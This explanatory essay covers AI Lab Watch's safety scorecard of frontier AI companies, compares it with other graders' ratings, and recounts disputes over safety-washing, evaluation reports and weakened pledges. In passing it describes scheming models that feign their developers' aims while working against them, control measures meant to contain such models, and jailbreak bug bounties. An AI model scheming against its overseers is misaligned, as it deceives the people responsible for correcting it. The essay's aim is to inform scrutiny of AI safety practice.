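# AI Lab Watch: ranking AI companies on safety, and the dispute over safety-washing

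## What AI Lab Watch was and what its author concluded

AI Lab Watch was a website that graded the leading AI companies on how well they were preparing for the risk that their own products might cause a catastrophe. Its author, Zach Stein-Perlman, listed what such a company ought to do, searched public information for signs that each company was doing it, and gave marks. People in the field call companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "frontier" companies or labs because they build frontier models. RAND, an American research institute, defines these as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their day. Stein-Perlman worried about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as final, caused by AI systems much more powerful than those that existed when he was grading.

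The site launched on April 30, 2024. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described it as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He had wanted it to get public attention, but some weeks before the launch he concluded that it wasn't on track to get any. He told readers he was publishing it largely to find out whether it was worth continuing.

He continued for about seventeen months, and the project, at first unfunded, gained funding during that time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $371,000 for AI Lab Watch from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, through Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong. Lightcone also designed the second version of the site, and Stein-Perlman redid its content from scratch. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced that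 version in May 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information.

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, ending at least his systematic verdicts on the companies. He left a note there saying he might return or hand it to someone else. The accompanying newsletter ended the same month after twenty issues, according to Reletter's directory page *AI Lab Watch*. On one of his forum profiles, he said he was researching donation opportunities. By 2026 he had changed this to prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy, which means working out what donors should fund if they care most about the very long run.

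### Some terms

In the 2025 version, Anthropic came first with 27% of the available marks. Companies were scored against a fixed list, not against each other, so Anthropic could lead its rivals and still miss most of the marks. One reader pointed out at the launch that a lab could come first and still produce a catastrophe.

Much of what Stein-Perlman graded was company documents. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and Stein-Perlman often uses "RSP" for any company's framework. The tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations or "evals", check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Companies publish the results and explain why they think the model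 is safe to release.

Outsiders mostly have to take these documents on trust, which leaves room for "safety-washing", or gaining a reputation for safety that one's conduct does not earn. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed the term on LessWrong on July 1, 2022, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies advertise themselves as kinder to the environment than they are. His AI example was a start-up that set out to train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl had searched for the word beforehand and found little, but a commenter recalled hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018, mostly on Twitter and maybe on Slack. That earlier date rests on one person's memory, though several people may well have come up with such an easy pun.

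Vaintrob (2023), who wrote *Beware safety-washing*, had already drafted a post on the idea before noticing Scholl's. Vaintrob's post is more useful because it explains how a company might safety-wash. The company could choose whichever definition of safety is convenient, or set up a safety team, show it off to journalists and give it little power. Some people will then work for a dangerous company, or invest in it, because they don't know what it is doing. A company that already has a good reputation for safety also has less reason to do the work that would justify it. Vaintrob suggested outside standards as one remedy, but warned that companies can game those too. AI Lab Watch was roughly an attempt to provide such standards, by one man without inside access.

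### Best of the field, and not good enough

Stein-Perlman consistently held that Anthropic leads on safety and that no company does enough. In mid-2024, he called Anthropic "the best frontier AI lab on safety" at the top of *Asks for Anthropic* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a long list of things he wanted it to do better. He added that a list for any other lab would have most of the same items and lots more. In the discussion under the list, he said it was reasonable to want to boost Anthropic because the other labs are substantially less safe, but to want it to slow down if the others did not exist.

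In a comment from early 2025, Stein-Perlman said he thought safety at Google DeepMind depended more on whether the leadership would agree to do "moderately costly things" than on the quality of the safety team's plans. He thought the same of Anthropic. He still put those two and OpenAI above every other AI company, and by August 2025 he was writing that companies outside the three were doing basically nothing on safety.

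The case for "not good enough" sits in his posts on particular subjects, four of which matter most here.

### Safety frameworks

Many companies had promised to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. About half did, including Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon. Stein-Perlman read the new frameworks that week and called them and the earlier ones "mostly toothless".

He reasoned that a framework has to contain thresholds beyond which a model might be dangerous, a way to test whether a model has reached them, a plan for what to do then, and some means of holding the company to it. A company could write a document that looks like this but changes nothing. It could set the thresholds very high or leave them vague, leave the tests unspecified, promise in general terms to make the model safe, and let nobody check. Such a document is worth little more than a promise to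 be careful, and he thought the new frameworks were basically like this. In a serious framework, a company would commit to a way of finding out whether its safeguards work. For instance, it might hire skilled attackers to try to misuse the model, and count the safeguards as adequate only if the attackers failed or had to work so hard that the model was no help.

He called Anthropic's policy "fine", with sizable exceptions. It defined safeguards only up to the third of Anthropic's safety levels and included little accountability. It also had nothing on what researchers call control, meaning measures to limit the damage from a model that may be scheming (pretending to share its developers' aims while working against them).

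Stein-Perlman's February survey got one thing wrong. A reader pointed out that xAI's draft named particular tests and set reasonably low numerical thresholds, and he conceded most of the point. xAI replaced the draft later in 2025 with a finished framework, which he called "dreadful", so that part of the survey is out of date. His general complaint has held up better. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a report from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the report, and existential safety was the weakest category across the industry.

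### Evaluation reports

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all publishing test results and concluding from them that their models, or a particular model, lacked the most dangerous abilities. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that these conclusions mostly didn't follow from what the companies had published.

For example, OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for o3, its model from that spring. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, the point at which it can no longer distinguish between strong models. On the other three, o3 matched the human experts or beat them substantially. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. That could be right, because a model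 might outscore experts on written questions and still be of little use to an amateur in a laboratory. But the conclusion needs that argument, and OpenAI hadn't made it or said what result would have changed its conclusion.

Stein-Perlman criticized Anthropic, the company he ranked first, in much the same way. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 together with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and accepted that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities. It maintained that Sonnet 4 stayed below the "thresholds of concern" and so didn't need the stronger safeguards. But it didn't explain what the thresholds meant for most of the tests, or which tests the decision depended on, and Stein-Perlman thought at least two of the thresholds were absurd. Anthropic also observed repeatedly that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This is true but doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe, since a model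 can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. He also noticed in a footnote that Anthropic had declared one biology test saturated for an earlier model, and no longer valid for ruling out danger. For the Claude 4 models, it reported scores below that test's threshold without mentioning this.

His other complaint concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. If the tester withholds a useful tool, or the model gives up early or formats an answer badly, the score comes out too low, and a real user could fix all of those problems. His best evidence comes from part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR, an independent evaluator, had earlier got 0.51 for the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic got 0.21 for Sonnet 3.6, so the two testers' scores for the same model differ by 0.30, ten times the 0.03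 difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Stein-Perlman assumed that the reason was worse elicitation at Anthropic. That is a natural guess, but Anthropic had cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. DeepMind's results are clearer evidence. On its one test of AI research ability, its model scored about 0.15 when allowed a single attempt, and about 0.72 when DeepMind recalculated the score to allow several.

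One commenter disagreed and defended very high thresholds, arguing that the tests don't require the long memory or on-the-job learning that real work does, so a high score means less than it seems to. Stein-Perlman wrote under the same post that he didn't expect test results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice.

The biological part of this analysis went out of date within three months. By late August 2025, he reported, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI conceded that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and relied on safeguards to argue that the models were safe. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their filters against misuse were robust. DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its filters.

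### Theft of model weights

Filters don't prevent someone from stealing the model itself. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities, has the model. RAND grades protection for weights from security level 1 to 5, where level 5 means withstanding the top operations of the most capable states. In mid-2025 Stein-Perlman compared the companies' published policies with that scale and found that they planned for level 3 or 4 even for very powerful AI, which he called "very inadequate".

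The argument for good security is that it lets a company take time for safety without losing its lead to a thief. A company that builds a model that greatly speeds up AI research might want to spend some months making it safe before going further. If a rival or a foreign government can steal the weights at once, the delay would let the thief take the lead, so the company doesn't wait. But level 5 security is expensive and slows development, so a company that adopts it alone also falls behind, and Stein-Perlman did not expect any company to do so without coordination. In the meantime, he asked companies to publish the level of security they would adopt if nobody were racing them, and to admit it when they fall short.

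Anthropic again had the strongest stated aim, as the only company that said it aimed to protect weights from states. But it had given no details, and he didn't find the aim credible without them. He also noticed that shortly before Anthropic's current standard was due to take effect, the company had narrowed it so that it no longer required protection against many insiders. He thought this was presumably because Anthropic couldn't meet the old version. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker likewise judged that the frontier labs were not on track even to have the option of level 5.

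In the same post he wrote that strong security wasn't yet necessary for the models of mid-2025, but would be once AI greatly accelerated AI research. He thought level 5 would take a couple of years to prepare, so the remark wasn't a reason to wait.

### Lobbying

His last post in the site's newsletter, in September 2025, surveyed what the companies wanted from governments. He wrote that strong regulation was "not on the table" and that every American frontier company opposed it to some degree. This is the judgment in the survey most tied to its date, since it describes the bills and politics of that autumn.

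The companies differed on the weaker measures under consideration at the time, and Anthropic's positions were usually better. Anthropic supported SB 53, a light California bill on frontier AI, which OpenAI opposed. It also opposed federal preemption, which would have national law override state AI laws. Meta and OpenAI supported preemption, and Google endorsed it alongside a light federal framework. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had lobbied against the relevant part of the European Union's AI Act, and Anthropic had not. Yet Stein-Perlman wrote that Anthropic basically opposed any regulation beyond transparency rules, which make companies disclose what they are doing. His own impression was that SB 53 and a similar proposal in New York were too weak to make much difference, and he counted them as substantially good only because experts he trusted thought so.

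Anthropic also didn't lead on every bill. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, endorsed SB 1047, a stronger California bill proposed in 2024. Stein-Perlman would later call xAI's safety framework dreadful. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some, and wrote to the governor that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Many people took that letter as support, but Stein-Perlman classified it as neutral.

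## How the scores were made and how far they can be trusted

Stein-Perlman scored companies against a list of criteria, for example that a company should run experiments to find out whether its models make people better at causing serious harm. He gave each company a percentage on each criterion, based on public information. He then grouped the criteria into seven categories, weighted the criteria and the categories, and added up the weighted scores.

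AI Lab Watch weights each criterion by how much the thing it measures currently matters for safety and how much the criterion reveals about that thing. An important practice that outsiders can't observe could therefore get a low weight or be left off the list.

Risk assessment, the most heavily weighted category, covers dangerous-capability evaluations and preparations to check whether models will behave well when the stakes are high. Scheming prevention covers catching models that scheme, or using them safely even if they do, especially inside the company. Research covers publishing work on extreme risks and helping outside researchers. Misuse prevention covers models that customers reach through an API, where the company runs the model and can filter its inputs and outputs. Security covers protecting model weights and code from the most capable attackers by the time AI massively speeds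 up research. The last two categories are sharing information about risks, and planning for the possibility that dangerous abilities arrive soon and safety is hard.

These were the scores on July 13, 2025, in percent:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
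| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing risk information | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | 100 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

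Anthropic's total works out like this:

0.27×44 + 0.21×3 + 0.14×68 + 0.12×12 + 0.12×3 + 0.08×35 + 0.06×14 ≈ 27.5

Over three quarters of Anthropic's 27% score comes from risk assessment (11.9 points) and safety research (9.5 points). Scheming, misuse, security and planning carry 51% of the weight, and Anthropic got 3.3 points from the four combined. The 27% is therefore a poor guide to how Anthropic did in most categories, since it did fairly well on testing models and publishing research and got almost nothing for the rest.

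The scorecard graded each company against a fixed list, so Anthropic's 27% did not depend on how its rivals did. A company that matched the best score in every category would have had only about 29%, so nearly all the points Anthropic lacked were points no company had earned. Reports that Anthropic came first but omit the 27% show only how it compared with other companies.

### Whether other weights change the order

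Stein-Perlman calls the weights and the scores on particular criteria largely judgment calls, so it's worth checking how much the companies' ranking depends on the weights. The recalculations below use his category scores but were not published by him.

If all seven categories count equally, the order stays the same, with Anthropic at about 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. If only scheming, security and planning count, with their relative weights unchanged, DeepMind comes first with about 10%, followed by Anthropic with about 5% and OpenAI with about 1%. Those three categories carry 39% of the weight on the site, and would have to carry about 73% for DeepMind to overtake Anthropic overall.

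That is a big change, but someone who thinks the danger lies mostly in scheming models and stolen weights might want to make it, because they have little reason to give a company many marks for sharing information. The comparison then rests on category scores like 8% against 3%, and 5% against 3%. Both companies do badly on these, and marking one criterion differently might reverse which company leads in some categories.

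The scores were also fairly stable while the site lasted. In the September 2025 version, when Stein-Perlman had stopped maintaining the site, every company's score in each of the five most heavily weighted categories was within five points of its July score.

### Objections to the numbers

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why there were so many numbers on the website if Stein-Perlman didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute, and that a more cautious presentation would fail to convey real information. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, who had done some of the design, argued that the numbers let readers go straight to the rows where companies differ most, or where scores are unusually high or low, instead of facing a huge amount of prose. In the July table, those rows would be safety research,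 where scores run from 0% to 68%, and scheming, where no company scored above 8%.

Anders Lindström thought it was "silly to give a score based on guesswork". When other readers disagreed, he asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the thread answered.

A score of 37% means that a company earned 37% of the marks Stein-Perlman offered, based on his judgment of the evidence. It isn't a probability of avoiding catastrophe, and a score of 54% doesn't mean a company is twice as safe as one with 27%. Habryka's defense supports reading the scores this way, but it doesn't show how much danger a missing mark represents.

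When the site launched in 2024, one commenter found the security scores suspicious and thought they might be backward, because companies like Google and Microsoft run huge cloud businesses and have spent many years learning to protect valuable data, while Anthropic and OpenAI are start-ups. In the 2025 version, DeepMind had the highest security score, but it was only 5%, and Microsoft had 0%. Outsiders can't really settle whether the scores are backward, because companies rarely disclose how they protect model weights, and a zero can mean either that a company does nothing or that it publishes nothing.

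The first version also marked down companies that release model weights for anyone to download. Commenters pointed out that a company might use an excellent risk assessment on a weak model and reasonably conclude that releasing the weights was fine. Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed here and that some of the site's wording contradicted his own principle. The rewritten misuse category was about API deployments. Meta and DeepSeek, which released weights, still got 0% in it, but so did xAI and Microsoft, so open weights can't be the whole explanation.

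The commenter who questioned the security scores also argued that marks for voluntary promises reward lip service, and that companies can easily describe work on more powerful AI as safety research. He wanted more credit for the constraints on leaders at large, old companies. He also wanted points for how companies behave toward legislation, which he suspected differed more between them than much of what the site measured. Stein-Perlman was open to using a good account of the companies' lobbying if he found one, and later wrote his own. But none of the seven categories in the 2025 table is about lobbying or internal governance, so readers who think commercial pressure will decide what companies do in a crisis won't find much about it in the total.

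### How other graders ranked the companies

The best-known alternative is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. For the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, 2026, covering 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent the companies a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, using absolute standards and deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The overall grade is an average of the domain grades. The institute's home page still featured this edition in early December 2026.

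SaferAI, a nonprofit research organization, assesses a much narrower subject in more detail. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, it gives the passage the score is based on, the reasoning, and what the company could do to improve. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria only test whether a framework describes a process, so a company can get marks for having a threshold even if it is far too high.

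The table shows how the graders rated five companies they all covered. The July 2025 column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). Scores in that edition and later ones run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | C+ (2.64) | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
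| OpenAI | 17% | C (2.10) | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | C− (1.76) | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 5% | D (1.06) | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | 3% | D (1.23) | 16% | F (0.65) |

All three graders ranked Anthropic first, though none gave it a good mark. They disagreed about second place: in the same month of 2025, Stein-Perlman chose DeepMind and the Institute's panel chose OpenAI. SaferAI put OpenAI one point behind Anthropic and ranked DeepMind fifth of twelve, behind Meta and G42. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues attribute DeepMind's low rank to vague wording and Meta's higher rank to more explicit commitments on modeling and monitoring risks. SaferAI graded only the companies' frameworks, whereas the other two graders also gave credit for published research and information about models.

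The agreement about first place is weaker evidence than it looks, because the graders borrowed from one another. The Institute's own panel did its grading, but the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on safety frameworks, and Stein-Perlman's tracking of safety research for its section on existential safety. SaferAI cited AI Lab Watch as evidence that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded cyberattack thresholds that xAI had put in its draft framework but dropped from the final one. All three graders also relied mostly on documents that the companies had chosen to publish. If Anthropic is just better at writing and publishing them, all three would tend to rank it too high.

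Despite the borrowing, the graders didn't agree on everything. In a set of detailed scores for the 2025 Index, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) puts Meta ahead of Anthropic, 33% to 28%. Anthropic ranked first overall without leading in every part.

SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The ceiling was 51% and the median score was 18%, so companies could do much better without inventing anything. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and the low scores partly reflect how young risk management in AI is.

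Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Grades and weakened pledges

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause on its own if it couldn't make a dangerous model safe enough. Its replacement promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One of the Institute's reviewers wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel found similar changes at other companies. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, DeepMind had effectively voided its pause commitments, and Meta had backed away from its own. If every company may relax its commitments when a rival does, the least careful company can end up setting the standard for all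 of them.

Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) to a B− in the edition that criticized the retreat. The reviewers liked the new framework's detail and its provisions for outside review, which apparently outweighed the weaker pledge. That judgment is defensible, but someone who saw only the grade would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

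Small changes in the overall grades mean even less. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the same two editions because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. In existential safety, the domain closest to what Stein-Perlman cared about, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ in 2026, DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed.

Articles can repeat a company's first-place ranking without its grade. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, opened an article on the 2026 Index by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. He was criticizing Anthropic and put "safest" in quotation marks in his title, but "the safest company" is still an odd way to report the C+ that the panel gave it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was more careful and noted that the scores don't certify how safely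 any particular model performs.

### What public information misses

A grader who works from published documents can't catch what a company hasn't published. For example, in May 2025 Anthropic first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that, until April 2026, the filters hadn't been running on its contractors' conversations with the models, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This gap already existed when Stein-Perlman gave Anthropic the best score for misuse prevention in July 2025. It might not have changed the score, since that category was about API deployments, but he had no way of considering it.

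Evaluators can also test the models themselves instead of relying on company documents. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on a tracker that grades how models behave as autonomous agents. It found large differences, with open-weight models doing worst. Such tests don't depend on how well a company writes, but they can't show whether the company has a plan for a more dangerous model or could prevent one from being stolen.

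Another way is to show outsiders unpublished material. Anthropic did this in 2026 with METR, the independent evaluator whose test results Stein-Perlman had compared with Anthropic's. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

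The public sentence left out that doubt, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anyone grading the public report would not have seen how uncertain this was.

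In May, METR (2026) had already found that the same section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* had made much the same criticism of the companies' test reports a year earlier, using only public documents. Outsiders can evidently spot a missing argument, but they can't find out whether the company has a better one in private.

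METR's access also improved during the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. For the November work, METR had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

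Under the new terms, Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on what was removed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers still have to take METR's word for a good deal.

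These findings are hard to fit into a ranking because companies that let evaluators in give them more chance to find embarrassing things than companies that keep them out. To compare companies fairly, a grader would need similar access to each of them and similar rights to publish.

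## Does praising the best company excuse it or improve it?

According to the laundering account, a ranking can have the same effects as safety-washing even if the grader is honest and the company doesn't boast. Suppose a grader announces that a company came first with 27%, and journalists and recruiters report that it came first but leave out the score. The company then has willing staff and less reason to improve, the effects Vaintrob expected from safety-washing, and legislators treat its advice on regulation as coming from the responsible company.

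If rankings improve companies by putting pressure on them, a company's low score and the list of failings behind it matter more than its rank. The company can see from the public list what to fix, and worried employees can show the list to their managers. When one company fixes an item, critics can ask its rivals why they haven't.

A ranking could easily both excuse the best company and improve it. The company might fix the easy items on the list and let its good reputation distract from the harder ones, so it helps to ask how much money or effort each improvement took.

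### The argument over Anthropic in 2024

People argued about this most directly under *Asks for Anthropic*, which Stein-Perlman posted shortly before August 8, 2024. He wanted Anthropic to let outside auditors test its models and publish their findings, to use control measures against scheming models, to stop advocating against good policy, and to give up contracts that forbid former employees to criticize it. He had called Anthropic the best lab on safety, and he addressed the list to it because it was the most likely to listen. He worried that the list would be bad publicity for the company, and two and a half days later he decided that publishing it had been a poor use of everyone's attention.

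Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, who had seen most of the list two weeks earlier, replied that many of the requests were impossible to carry out. He said that control was a research area less than a year old and that AI safety had no established auditors or audit standards. He asked how Anthropic would choose among dozens of organizations if they all asked to audit a model, and how it would stop them from leaking their access. On many other points, he disputed the facts or thought Anthropic had already found the best tradeoff. He said employees rarely discuss these issues in public because it is exhausting, and that a "loud minority" made the AI safety community the most hostile place he spent time in.

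Adam Scholl, who had proposed the word "safetywashing" two years before, guessed that it was stressful because Anthropic's plan was so hard to defend. As he understood it, Anthropic meant to build a mind far smarter than any human and do "periodic vibe checks" along the way. Joseph Miller called this an obvious straw man, though he thought the point was basically correct. A user called TsviBT disagreed that it was a straw man and compared Anthropic to people piling up hot uranium upwind of a city. The people in this analogy have documents, detectors and leaders they trust, but they can't explain what a safe pile would look like.

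Stein-Perlman answered that there was "inaction risk": if Anthropic didn't make powerful AI, someone less careful would.

The user aysja disagreed, arguing that nobody knows how to build this technology safely. A careful company can therefore make only small improvements, and at that level the differences between companies feel "kind of like noise". In aysja's view, Anthropic was better than OpenAI, but asking people to judge safety plans by comparison showed "a bit of a missing mood", meaning it lacked the alarm the situation called for. The user also argued that Anthropic was speeding up the race by building more capable models and lobbying against regulation.

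Part of this seems right, because "OpenAI is worse" is a weak answer to someone who asks whether Anthropic should be building these models at all. But the differences between companies could be large even if nobody knows how to build the models safely. Suppose one company had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and another had 15%. Even though both risks would be intolerable, it would matter a great deal which company built the dangerous model. To call the difference noise, aysja would have to show that it is tiny or that nobody can measure it. The second is easier to argue, given how little the companies disclose.

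Stein-Perlman then conceded that Anthropic had no "real plan" in TsviBT's sense, but didn't think this was a big deal. He thought Anthropic making powerful AI was likely better than what would happen otherwise, and that evaluating a lab "in a vacuum" was a mistake.

This only works if Anthropic replaces some of the danger from its rivals instead of adding to it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't stop building because Anthropic builds. Anthropic might still help by getting to the most dangerous models first and handling them better, or by developing safety methods that others copy. But it might also make its rivals hurry. Stein-Perlman referred to "various facts about Anthropic" without listing them, and he didn't answer the charge about speeding up the race. The replies were making him sad and distracted, and he asked people to stop.

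A supporter in the same thread gave some of the missing reasons. They agreed that Anthropic was the best lab and felt "not very worried" about it. When questioned, though, they put the chance that Anthropic would directly cause an existential catastrophe at 2–5%, which they called "wildly high in an absolute sense". The risk from the other labs seemed even higher to them.

The low figure depended partly on a guess that Anthropic would fall behind because it had less capital than OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That makes it a poor measure of how careful Anthropic was, because a reckless company that never catches up is also unlikely to cause the catastrophe. The supporter also expected that, if Anthropic could set off a runaway acceleration in AI progress, it would more likely than not pause long enough for other labs to take the lead. Anthropic's policy change in 2026 makes that much harder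 to believe, though the supporter had warned that Anthropic might walk back its commitments at a critical moment.

In the last reply, TsviBT wrote that Anthropic could plausibly claim to be doing good if it said publicly that neither it nor anyone else had a credible plan, that it was keeping up only for the small chance of helping, and that it would be better if everyone stopped, including Anthropic. Even then, TsviBT wouldn't really have trusted the company.

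This objection to Stein-Perlman's argument isn't decisive, because Anthropic could be less dangerous than whoever would replace it, whatever it says in public. But it is a sensible test of motive. A company that races only because others are racing should want a general halt, and asking for one would make a halt somewhat more likely. Its leaders might keep quiet because they think speaking out would reduce their influence with governments, but outsiders can't tell whether that is the real reason or an excuse.

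### What the companies changed

AI Lab Watch got Anthropic to answer. On May 1, the day after the site launched, Stein-Perlman (2024) reported in *Questions for labs* that he had sent several companies questions a week earlier and got almost nothing back. Anthropic's Hatfield-Dodds later sent him corrections and two pieces of information that weren't yet public: Anthropic would keep evaluating its models every three months after releasing them, and it had recently formalized a way for staff to report breaches of its safety policy. Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score on the first version of the site from 45 to 48. No other company had sent him substantive corrections by then.

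The score rose because the grader knew more, and he doesn't suggest that Anthropic changed anything in response to the site. Such exchanges also favor companies that talk to graders over those that ignore them.

The bug bounty, a program in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, looks more promising at first. Stein-Perlman had complained that Anthropic promised one over a year earlier and was the only frontier lab without one. On August 8, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), Anthropic announced it would pay hackers for universal jailbreaks, tricks that reliably get a model past its safeguards on many subjects. Stein-Perlman marked the request as done.

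But Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* disclosed that the company had already been running an invite-only program, so what Stein-Perlman had asked for partly existed. He hadn't known this, and in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform* he wondered how long it had been going on. Anthropic linked the new program to commitments it had made to the White House and under a G7 code of conduct, and nothing indicates that his request caused it. The program was also cheap, with rewards of up to $15,000.

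OpenAI is a similar case. It had promised to publish a scorecard of its models' risk levels, then released GPT-4o in 2024 without one, and Stein-Perlman repeatedly pointed this out. A short scorecard eventually appeared near the bottom of a web page. He wrote about its shortcomings, and five days later OpenAI published a fuller report with most of what he wanted. Perhaps OpenAI would have done so anyway. If his complaints helped, it was probably because he had caught the company breaking a specific promise, which is harder to dismiss than a low score.

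Outside auditing is the most expensive of his requests that Anthropic later went a long way toward meeting. In 2024 Hatfield-Dodds said that real auditors didn't exist yet. By 2026 METR had people working inside the company and publishing findings that embarrassed Anthropic. This came two years after the request, though, and nothing shows that the request led to it.

Stein-Perlman claimed very little for the site. Before the launch, he had given up on getting attention, and when a reader assumed the site was meant to pressure the labs, he replied that he had launched it without a sharp goal. Another reader suggested making a version simple enough to spread widely, but Stein-Perlman expected someone else to do that soon. A ranking that few people read can't do much to embarrass a company or improve its reputation.

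### Who repeats the praise

No clear example has surfaced of Anthropic, a recruiter or a newspaper citing the company's first place on AI Lab Watch without its score. Anthropic's critics in these disputes have not accused the site of laundering the company's reputation either. Mikhail Samin, one of the harshest, even uses the site as a source against Anthropic, citing its report that Anthropic's founders and OpenAI seem to have agreed not to disparage each other.

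Journalists do repeat Anthropic's general reputation without citing a score. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) defines the company by comparison with a rival, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* describes it as having long presented itself as the industry's most safety-conscious lab. But Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had admitted struggling to balance safety with profits, and Slashdot reported a broken pledge. Krishan's article on the AI Safety Index was also an attack. In all three, the company's good reputation made its failings more newsworthy, which supports the pressure account more than the laundering one.

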